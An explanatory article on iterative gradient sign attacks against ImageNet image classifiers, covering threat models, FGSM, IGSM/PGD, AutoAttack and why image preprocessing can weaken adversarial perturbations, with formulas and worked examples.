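# Iterative gradient sign attacks on ImageNet classifiers, and why image preprocessing can undo them

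## Adversarial images, ImageNet classifiers and what the attacker knows

An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The iterative gradient sign method (IGSM) is one of the simplest ways to make one. It starts with an ordinary photograph and repeatedly nudges the pixel values in whichever direction makes the classifier's answer worse. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as the "basic iterative method"; other researchers call it BIM or I-FGSM.

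Compressing an altered picture, resizing it or swapping some of its neighbouring pixels before classification often restores the correct label. Several research groups have therefore proposed preprocessing, meaning any change to an image before the classifier receives it, as a defence. Other groups then broke most of these defences with attacks designed to account for the preprocessing. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, but explaining why requires some definitions.

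### What an ImageNet classifier takes in and puts out

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. Attack experiments mostly use the smaller set from its annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set, which has 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Some categories are very fine-grained, including 120 breeds of dog. Researchers usually test attacks on the validation images.

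The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. Inception-v3, the network used in many of the early attack papers, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so an image contains 268,203 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The network outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per category, which add up to 1.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable category matches the human label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the human label is among the five most probable categories. The competition organisers allowed five guesses because each image has only one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which of the two the labeller chose.

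ImageNet classifiers do well on ordinary photographs. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error at about 5%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports 78.0% top-1 and 93.9% top-5 accuracy for Inception-v3.

### The loss, its gradient and the adversarial image

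The loss is a single number for how badly the classifier did on one image. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true category:

$$J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$$

Here X is the image and y is its true category. The loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives the true category a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01.

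The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list of 268,203 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so the attack takes little computation for anyone who has the weights.

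Athalye and colleagues call an image adversarial if it is close to the original under some measure of distance and the classifier gives it a label other than the true one. Kurakin and colleagues use the term more loosely, for every image the attack produces, including those that fail to fool a classifier. They also cite earlier findings that random noise, even when much larger, causes far fewer errors than an adversarial perturbation (the difference between the altered image and the original). Whether a perturbation causes errors therefore depends heavily on the direction in which each pixel changes.

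### How far the attacker may go

Researchers using IGSM most often measure how close an adversarial image is to the original by the largest change to any single pixel value, called the L∞ distance. The attacker may not change any value by more than a budget ε.

If a pixel's red value is 120, an attacker with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale may set it anywhere from 104 to 136. With ε = 4/255, the range is 116 to 124. The fraction is used when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where 4/255 is about 0.016 and 16/255 about 0.063. With ε = 16, a red value of 250 may fall to 234 but rise only to 255, the top of the scale. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 268,203 values in the image by the full amount at once. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below for most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive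 them at all.

The other measure is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the root. It limits the total and lets the attacker spend it unevenly, with large changes in a few places. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, divide it by the length of the original image and average over the N images in the test:

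$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_n - x'_n\rVert_2}{\lVert x_n\rVert_2}$$

For a flat grey image where every value is 128, changing every value by 16 gives a ratio of 16/128, or 0.125. Changing every value by 4 gives about 0.03. The same changes to a darker image give a higher ratio because the denominator is smaller.

These units are easy to mix up. Athalye and colleagues report L2 budgets as a root-mean-square change on the 0 to 1 scale. For their attack on the defences of Guo and colleagues, they give 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the summary table, next to a normalised distance of 0.01. The smaller figure must be right, because a normalised distance of 0.01 means that the perturbation's L2 norm is 1% of the image's. No pixel value exceeds 1, so the root-mean-square change can be at most 0.01.

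### Three grades of attacker knowledge

An *unaware attacker* has the classifier and its weights, and computes the perturbation against it without knowing that the images will be preprocessed. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues attacked a standard network, ResNet-50, then cropped, compressed or rebuilt the adversarial images before running the same network on them.

An *informed attacker* also knows the preprocessing and designs the attack for it. If the preprocessing is random, this attacker knows the range of possible outcomes but not which one will come up. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence that resizes each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at random within a 331-pixel frame. An informed attacker knows all of this except the size and position a given image will get.

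An *attacker without access* has neither the target model's weights nor its preprocessing. This attacker computes a perturbation on another model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and held them up to an image-recognition app on a phone, and the app mislabelled them even though it ran a different model from the one they had attacked.

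Experiments do not always fit a single level of attacker knowledge. Xie and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the random resizing but plans for only one outcome or a small set of them. They considered it computationally impossible to plan for all 12,528 possible outcomes.

In computer security, a "white-box" attacker can see inside the system, but researchers disagree about whether an attacker must see both a classifier and the preprocessing in front of it to count as white-box. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a neural network that cleans images before classification, and claimed better robustness to white-box attacks. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested the same denoiser and found it not robust in the white-box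 setting. Both claims can be true because Liao and colleagues computed their attacks against the classifier alone, while Athalye and Carlini computed theirs against the denoiser and the classifier together. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper term for their attacks.

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Terms in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | The bare classifier | "white-box" (Liao and colleagues), "gray-box" (Guo and colleagues), "vanilla" (Xie and colleagues), "oblivious" (Athalye and Carlini) |
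| Informed | The classifier and the preprocessing, but not its random draws | "white-box", "adaptive" (Athalye and colleagues) |
| Without access | Some other model | "black-box" (Kurakin and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Guo and colleagues) |

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are still in use, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both in the headings of its taxonomy of attacks. Readers of newer papers therefore have to check each time what the attacker was given.

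Researchers disagree about which attackers a defence should be judged against. Liao and colleagues argue that attackers rarely have access to a system's internals in practice, so robustness against attackers without that access is the more desirable goal. Athalye and Carlini reply that a serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence and try to get around it. They add that even an attacker without inside access may know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters. On security, Athalye and Carlini seem to be right. An operator can keep a model's weights secret, but the idea of compressing images before classifying them is public, and attackers can try it on their own models. Tests with attackers unaware of the defence are still useful for measuring how fragile a perturbation is when nobody has tried to make it robust.

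### Measuring the result

Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly, and its maximum depends on the images used. Xie and colleagues used only photographs that all their networks labelled correctly before the attack, so their maximum is 100%. Guo and colleagues did not filter their images this way, so their maximum is ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy of 76%. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be moderate in the first experiment but close to the maximum in the second.

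Success rates measure the same events from the attacker's side. An untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes at all, while a targeted attack has the harder task of making the classifier output one particular wrong label that the attacker picked in advance. The difference is large on ImageNet because 120 of the categories are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by changing the label from German shepherd to Doberman. Athalye and colleagues regard that as not very meaningful, so they report targeted success on ImageNet, with the target drawn at random. Random preprocessing complicates the count because the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Athalye and Carlini counted a targeted attack on a randomised defence as successful only if the classifier output the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

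For the effect of preprocessing on images that have already fooled the classifier, Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the classifier gives image X its true label y, and 0 otherwise. Let T be the image change under test, such as compression. Then, summing over all images k:

$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(X_k, y_k)\,\bigl[1 - C(X_k^{adv}, y_k)\bigr]\,C(T(X_k^{adv}), y_k)}{\sum_k C(X_k, y_k)\,\bigl[1 - C(X_k^{adv}, y_k)\bigr]}$$

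The bottom line counts the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. The top line counts those among them that it gets right again once T has been applied. Ten invented images show how this works, with compression as T:

| Images | Original | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | wrong | right | top and bottom |
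| 5 | right | wrong | wrong | bottom only |
| 6 and 7 | right | right | right | none |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | none |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | none |

The destruction rate is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Accuracy over all ten images falls from 80% on the originals to 30% under attack, and compression raises it to only 60%. Image 8 was classified correctly under attack but incorrectly after compression, which lowers the accuracy but doesn't affect the destruction rate. The rate also doesn't depend on how many images the attack fooled. If an attack fools a single image and compression restores the correct label, the destruction rate is 100%. The top-5 version of the rate counts a classification as right if the true label is among the five most probable.

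### Preprocessing without a usable gradient

With preprocessing, the system computes h(g(x)), where g is the preprocessing and h is the classifier. An informed attacker wants the gradient of the whole chain. This is easy to get for the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, because it is a deterministic neural network and the attacker can backpropagate through both parts.

Other preprocessing offers no such path because g is not differentiable, because it is random, or both. One method that Guo and colleagues tested reduces each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. In the simplest version, every value from 96 to 127 becomes the same level, so raising a value from 100 to 101 changes nothing, while going from 127 to 128 makes the output jump. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so multiplying the classifier's gradient by it gives the attacker no direction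 to follow. With the random resizing of Xie and colleagues, the attacker can compute a gradient for one size and position, but the next run will use another. Pixel deflection, the second defence that Athalye and Carlini examined, is both random and non-differentiable. It replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result.

"Non-gradient preprocessing" covers all of these cases. Guo and colleagues saw the lack of a gradient as a strength and attributed the success of their best defences to non-differentiability and randomness, but Athalye and colleagues saw it as a reason for suspicion. Without a gradient, adversarial images are harder to find by the usual method, but they may still exist within the budget, and another method may find them. This kind of apparent robustness is called gradient masking.

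If compression restores the correct label of an image that an attacker computed for the classifier alone, it has defeated only that image. Calling compression a defence means claiming that an attacker who knows about it cannot find a different image, within the same perturbation limit, that works. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack refutes this claim, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

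## How the iterative gradient sign method works

IGSM is an iterative version of an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value once, by the full budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from a simple approximation of the loss. The derivation explains why both attacks use only the sign of the gradient.

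### One large step: FGSM

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so Goodfellow and colleagues treated the loss near the original image as if it were linear:

$$J(X+\delta, y) \approx J(X, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the original image X, with one entry for each pixel value. The first term does not depend on δ. In the sum, each change δᵢ appears once, multiplied by its own gradient entry, and the limit ε applies to each change separately. The attacker can therefore maximise the terms one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Both add ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The size of gᵢ determines how much a pixel contributes, but every pixel should move the full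 distance regardless. This gives FGSM:

$$X^{adv} = X + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_X J(X, y)\bigr)$$

Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself, not its sign.

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|, which can be large even when each entry is tiny. Suppose |gᵢ| averages 0.00001 per grey level over the 268,203 entries for a 299 by 299 colour image. With ε = 2, the predicted rise is 2 × 268,203 × 0.00001, or about 5.4. If the loss started at 0.1, it would rise to about 5.5, and the probability of the true label would fall from 90% to about 0.4%. Random noise of the same size does little because its contributions mostly cancel. If the attacker chose each sign by coin toss, the loss would typically change by only about 0.01.

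For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on the 0 to 1 scale) raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also changed the label GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph by changing each pixel value by at most one grey level.

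*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks behave less linearly along the line from an image to its FGSM version than along random directions. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor predictor of how the network behaves at the end of an FGSM step.

### Many small steps: IGSM

IGSM deals with this by taking a small step and then computing the gradient again. It starts at the original image, X₀ = X, and repeats

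$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\bigl\{X_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_X J(X_N, y)\bigr)\bigr\}$$

where α is the step size. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Run one backward pass to get the gradient at the current image.
3. Replace every entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, in the rare case that the entry is exactly zero).
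4. Multiply these signs by α and add them to the pixel values.
5. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original image, or outside the range 0 to 255.

For a candidate image X′, the clipping rule for each pixel value is

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\{X'\} = \min\bigl\{255,\; X+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\varepsilon,\; X'\}\bigr\}$$

Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, with ε = 16 and α = 1. If the gradient for that value stays positive, the value reaches 136 after 16 steps, and clipping keeps it there. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the value stays near 120. Because clipping is always relative to the original image, extra steps can't move a pixel further than FGSM could and only give the attack more chances to choose a direction. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterative attacks do not always change pixels by the full ε and that their perturbations look finer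 than FGSM's.

In their experiments, they set α to 1 and the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 5 iterations for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to let pixels reach the limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable. Each iteration needs a forward and backward pass, so 20 iterations take about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

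Many later papers instead set α = ε/T for T iterations. A pixel then reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction in every iteration, whereas the 2016 rule at ε = 16 allows four more iterations than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

### A two-pixel example

Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two pixel values, and suppose that the loss, counted from its starting level, is

$$J = x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 - 0.35\,x_2^2$$

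The gradient is (1, 0.2 − 0.7x₂). The attacker starts at (0, 0) with a budget of ε = 2.

| Attack | Changes (x₁, x₂) | Loss | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| FGSM, one step of 2 | (2, 2) | 1.0 | (1, −1.2) |
| IGSM, first step of 1 | (1, 1) | 0.85 | (1, −0.5) |
| IGSM, second step of 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | (1, 0.2) |

Both gradient entries are positive at the start, so FGSM raises both pixels by 2. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.4, but the actual loss is only 1.0 because the squared term grows quickly. Changing the second pixel makes the attack worse.

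IGSM also starts by raising both pixels. At (1, 1), the second gradient entry is now −0.5, so the next step lowers x₂ back to 0 and raises x₁ to 2. The loss is now twice that of FGSM with the same budget.

Iteration fits the perturbation to the shape of one network's loss around one image. In this example, the second step went in the right direction only because the loss curves downwards in x₂. On another network with the linear loss x₁ + 0.2x₂, the FGSM perturbation would give a loss of 2.4 and the IGSM perturbation 2.0.

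### How the attacks compared in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues compared three attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception-v3 and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128. FGSM roughly halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget. Accuracy then stayed about level up to ε = 32 and fell almost to zero at ε = 128, but by then people could not recognise the pictures either. IGSM lowered accuracy more than FGSM for budgets below 48 and stopped improving above that.

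The third attack was a targeted version of IGSM. To get more interesting errors than a confusion between dog breeds, Kurakin and colleagues aimed each image at the category to which the network gave the lowest probability, written y_LL:

$$X_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\bigl\{X_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_X J(X_N, y_{LL})\bigr)\bigr\}$$

The minus sign makes the attack lower the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the true one. The classifier might then label a picture of a dog as an aeroplane. The step size and number of iterations were the same as for IGSM.

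The 2016 comparison appeared only as a graph. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave figures for an ordinarily trained Inception-v3 with 78.3% top-1 accuracy on unaltered images:

| Accuracy under attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSM, top-1 | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| IGSM, top-5 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
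| Least-likely class, top-1 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Least-likely class, top-5 | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

FGSM left top-1 accuracy at about 31% to 37% for budgets from 2 to 32, so IGSM was only moderately stronger. The least-likely-class version was far stronger at every budget of 4 or more. These figures measure how often the classifier still predicted the true label, so any wrong prediction counts as an error, even if it isn't the target class.

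It is odd that IGSM left a quarter of the images correctly classified at ε = 16. For those images the attack seems to have made hardly any progress: the true label stayed in first place for 25.9% of all images and was in second to fifth place for only another 2.9%. A possible cause is the gradient formula that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give for this loss:

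$$\nabla_X J(X, y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_X z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_X z_i$$

The z values are the network's raw scores, which it converts into the probabilities p. When p_y, the probability of the true label, is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is nearly zero. Rounding can then make the whole gradient zero, which leaves the pixels unchanged. The least-likely-class attack does not have this problem at the start, because its target has a probability close to 0, so the first factor is close to −1.

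That would fit the table, but it is only a guess. Inception-v3 is by default trained with label smoothing, which discourages probabilities very close to 1. In any case, the method can push accuracy below 26%. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and steps of one grey level, and needed a median of three steps per image. They report that such attacks can often drive the accuracy of undefended models very close to zero.

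### Targets, stopping and random starts

Researchers use several versions of IGSM under the same name, and the differences affect the images that come out.

The attacker first chooses between a targeted and an untargeted attack. A targeted attack can replace y_LL in the least-likely-class formula with any class, including a random one or one the attacker cares about.

Versions of the attack also differ in when they stop. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), which uses the name "Iterative Gradient Sign Method", describes a version that stops as soon as the label is wrong. Kurakin and colleagues fixed the number of iterations in advance. According to Doldo and colleagues, the standard implementations in three common attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) also run every iteration without checking for success.

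Early stopping can make the perturbation much smaller than its stated budget. If the label changes after three steps of size 1, no pixel value has changed by more than 3, even if ε is 16. The image is also only just misclassified, whereas continuing the attack usually makes the network more confident in the wrong label. Two papers that report "IGSM with ε = 16" may therefore be testing a defence on very different images.

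Doldo and colleagues added a second reason to stop. With a fixed step size and no randomness, the current image alone determines the next one, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same loop forever. In the two-pixel example, the third step moves from (2, 0) to (3, 1), clipping brings it back to (2, 1), and the fourth step returns to (2, 0). The highest loss within the budget is between these two points, at x₂ ≈ 0.29, which steps of size 1 cannot reach.

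Such loops were common on images where the attack failed. Stopping at the first success or the first repeated image gave the same accuracy estimate as running every iteration, and took about a tenth of the iterations on several ImageNet models. This saving matters because the usual recommendation is 1,000 or more iterations per image.

The third choice is where to start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the attack many times, each time from a random point within the budget. They also recast the iterative attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising within limits. "Projection" means moving a point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, which for a per-pixel limit is the same as clipping.

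Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several small images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. The final losses were all similar, although the perturbations were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD. This has been a useful working assumption, but Croce and Hein later found many defences that looked considerably more robust under PGD than under a more varied set of attacks.

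Researchers no longer use the names consistently. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes PGD from BIM only by the random start. Croce and Hein use "PGD" with or without a random start, and Doldo and colleagues start PGD from the original image, which makes it the same as IGSM. In 2018, Prakash and colleagues left PGD out of their ImageNet tests because they thought it scaled poorly to large images. That reason now looks weak, since an iteration of PGD takes as much computation as one of IGSM and researchers routinely use PGD on ImageNet.

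### What taking the sign discards

Taking the sign of the gradient turns entries of 0.8 and 0.00000001 both into 1. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives this example and proposes a rescaling that instead produces 1.46 and 0.54, which preserves some of the difference.

FGSM's derivation justifies using the gradient's sign only while the linear approximation holds. In the two-pixel example, an attacker could instead scale the first gradient, (1, 0.2), until its larger entry reached the budget. This single step ends at (2, 0.4) with a loss of 2.02, slightly better than two steps of IGSM, because it does not move the pixel with the weak gradient too far.

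Yet using the raw gradient instead of its sign tends to weaken the attack in practice. Yang and colleagues compared the two in seven-step attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attack. With signs, 86.9% of the perturbation's entries reached the limit, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 43.19%. With raw gradients, only 59.1% reached the limit, many stayed near zero, and accuracy was 44.54%. Clipping after every step contributed to the weaker result because it erased the differences in size that the raw gradient was supposed to preserve.

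Their remedy, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total of the raw gradients and never clips that total. It clips only a copy, which it uses to compute the next gradient and to produce the final image:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \alpha\,\nabla J\bigl(X + \mathrm{clip}(\delta_t)\bigr)$$

A pixel that has had many strong gradients in one direction therefore needs more than one opposing gradient to move off the limit. RGD lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 42.88%. On three ImageNet models, accuracy under RGD was 0 to 1.15 percentage points lower than under PGD at ε = 4/255, and 0.2 to 0.74 points lower at ε = 8/255.

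*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, describes RGD as consistently better than PGD, but the ImageNet margins are small and one of the comparisons at 4/255 was a tie. Doldo and colleagues, summarising earlier work, conclude that attacks without the sign often perform about as well as PGD given enough iterations. Using the sign makes the step size α easier to choose because it is a number of grey levels, whereas Yang and colleagues had to search over raw-gradient step sizes from 1 to 30,000 and beyond.

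Another objection is that sign steps don't converge. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, rewrite the sign of a gradient entry as gᵢ/|gᵢ|. IGSM then looks like gradient ascent with a step size of α/|gᵢ| for each pixel. This step size grows as the attack nears a peak and the gradient shrinks, but convergence normally requires the step size to shrink. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the same criticism of PGD and scales the steps by accumulated past gradients instead.

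Tao and colleagues computed IGSM perturbations with ε = 16/255 on a ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception-v3. The success rate peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and fell to 15.5% with twenty, the number that the 2016 rule prescribes for this budget. They attribute the drop to overshooting and oscillation, and propose step sizes that never increase. They prove convergence for a version that also uses momentum (an average over past gradients), but only if the loss is concave throughout the permitted region, which is not guaranteed for real networks.

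Their transfer result has another possible explanation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already suggested in 2016 that iterative attacks overfit to the network used to compute them. A falling success rate on a second network alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the loss on the first network may still have been rising.

### Current use in robustness tests

Most of the attack's basic design dates from 2014 to 2017, and it is still in everyday use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack a standard measure of robustness, but warns that this measure is sensitive to the attack's settings. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same update to models that answer questions about images, changing the pixels but not the text prompt.

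For published comparisons, many researchers now add AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which keeps PGD's basic step but adds momentum and adjusts the step size automatically. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes and observes the output.

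Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image found. One of the two versions uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a targeted form of the "difference of logits ratio", whose untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{true}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

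The numerator is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the true one. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so larger scores alone cannot flatten the gradient of an overconfident network.

Replacing the loss mattered more than adjusting the steps. Across 43 models, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the ordinary loss and 50.47% with the new loss. Auto-PGD, which adjusts the steps, reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%. Doldo and colleagues dispute this smaller benefit because they found that Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed steps and sometimes did worse.

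*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the current standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) says AutoAttack is popular because of its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied set of attacks. Researchers adapt it to the compute they have. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, one of AutoAttack's attacks, because it is ineffective against the models tested, and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports robustness under AutoAttack but uses ten-step PGD to measure how much robustness drops between training and test images.

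Estimates differ on how much the full suite adds on ImageNet. Doldo and colleagues report that accuracy under fixed-step PGD is typically within 1% of accuracy under RobustBench's suite. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports larger gaps for eleven RobustBench models at ε = 4/255, where accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD. The ranking of models can also change. One of the eleven was more accurate than another under PGD (48.4% versus 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% versus 43.1%), so a difference of two or three points under PGD alone is weak evidence that one defence is stronger.

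## Why changing the image weakens the perturbation

An IGSM perturbation fools a classifier through a very large number of tiny changes that all push its output the same way. Cropping, compressing or blurring the image disrupts their combined effect, but the classifier can usually still recognise the photograph. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this difference. The perturbation may lose its alignment with the gradient, leave the image only just misclassified, be too specific to one network and one pixel grid, or consist of fine detail that the preprocessing removes. These explanations overlap, and some results fit one but contradict another.

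Most of the measurements date from 2015 to 2019 and come from convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time.

### Losing the alignment with the gradient

Take a linear model with d pixel values, in which every weight has the same size c but the signs vary from pixel to pixel. Let its output be the margin, meaning the score of the true category minus the score of its strongest rival, so that the label is right as long as the margin is positive. A sign perturbation moves every value by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, while the contributions of random ±ε noise mostly cancel:

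$$\text{sign perturbation: } \varepsilon c d \qquad\qquad \text{random noise: about } \varepsilon c\sqrt{d}$$

The sign perturbation typically changes the margin √d times as much as random noise of the same size, or about 518 times as much for a 299 by 299 colour image. With the same invented figures as in the FGSM example (c = 0.00001 per grey level and ε = 2), it lowers the margin by 5.4, so an image with a margin of 3 gets the wrong label. Noise of the same size leaves the label unchanged. The ratio of 518 assumes equal weights, which give the highest possible value. If the weights followed a normal distribution around zero, the ratio would be about 413.

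Now suppose that preprocessing leaves only a fraction ρ of the alignment. The perturbation lowers the margin by ρεcd, and the label returns once this is less than the margin m:

$$\rho < \frac{m}{\varepsilon c d}$$

With a margin of 3, ρ must fall below 0.56 if ε = 2 and below 0.07 if ε = 16. The same compression could therefore undo a small perturbation but not a large one.

The value of ρ depends on the preprocessing. Let T be a linear change such as a crop, a resize or a blur, and let f be the margin that a real network gives. If f is close to linear around the changed image, then

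$$f\bigl(T(x+\delta)\bigr) \approx f(Tx) + \nabla f(Tx)\cdot T\delta$$

The last term is an inner product, the sum of each entry of the changed perturbation times the matching entry of the gradient at the changed image. The attacker chose the signs of δ to match gradients at or near the original image, so that the products would all have the same sign. T moves or blends the entries of δ, and the gradient is now taken at a different image, so many products change sign and the sum shrinks.

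Averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels is a simple case. In the linear model, if neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the average of four perturbation entries is usually much smaller than ε, and ρ is 1/4. If the four signs in every block agree, averaging leaves the perturbation unchanged and ρ is 1. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, so averaging barely changes the photograph.

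Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, tested how the gap between random and worst-case noise depends on the number of dimensions. They measured the smallest perturbation (in L2 distance) that changes the label when the attacker may search only a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace, that is, all combinations of m random directions. They proved that it is longer than the smallest unrestricted perturbation r* by a predictable factor:

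$$\lVert r_m\rVert_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\lVert r^*\rVert_2$$

A single random direction (m = 1) gives a factor of √d, with a wider range of error than for large m. The proof covers linear classifiers, and also classifiers whose boundaries between pairs of categories curve only slightly near the image. On two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, the average over 1,000 images was within 4% of the formula for every m from d/4 down to d/100. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d scaling for both kinds of noise, and reports that the bounds also accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks.

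Those results explain why random noise has so little effect, but they don't involve preprocessing. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) attacked three ImageNet networks and then cropped the images. They call this foveation, after the way the eye fixates on part of a scene. One of their attacks took the sign of the gradient once, as FGSM does, and scaled it to the smallest size that pushed the true category out of the top five. Cropping to the object raised top-5 accuracy from almost zero to between 68.6% and 72.9%.

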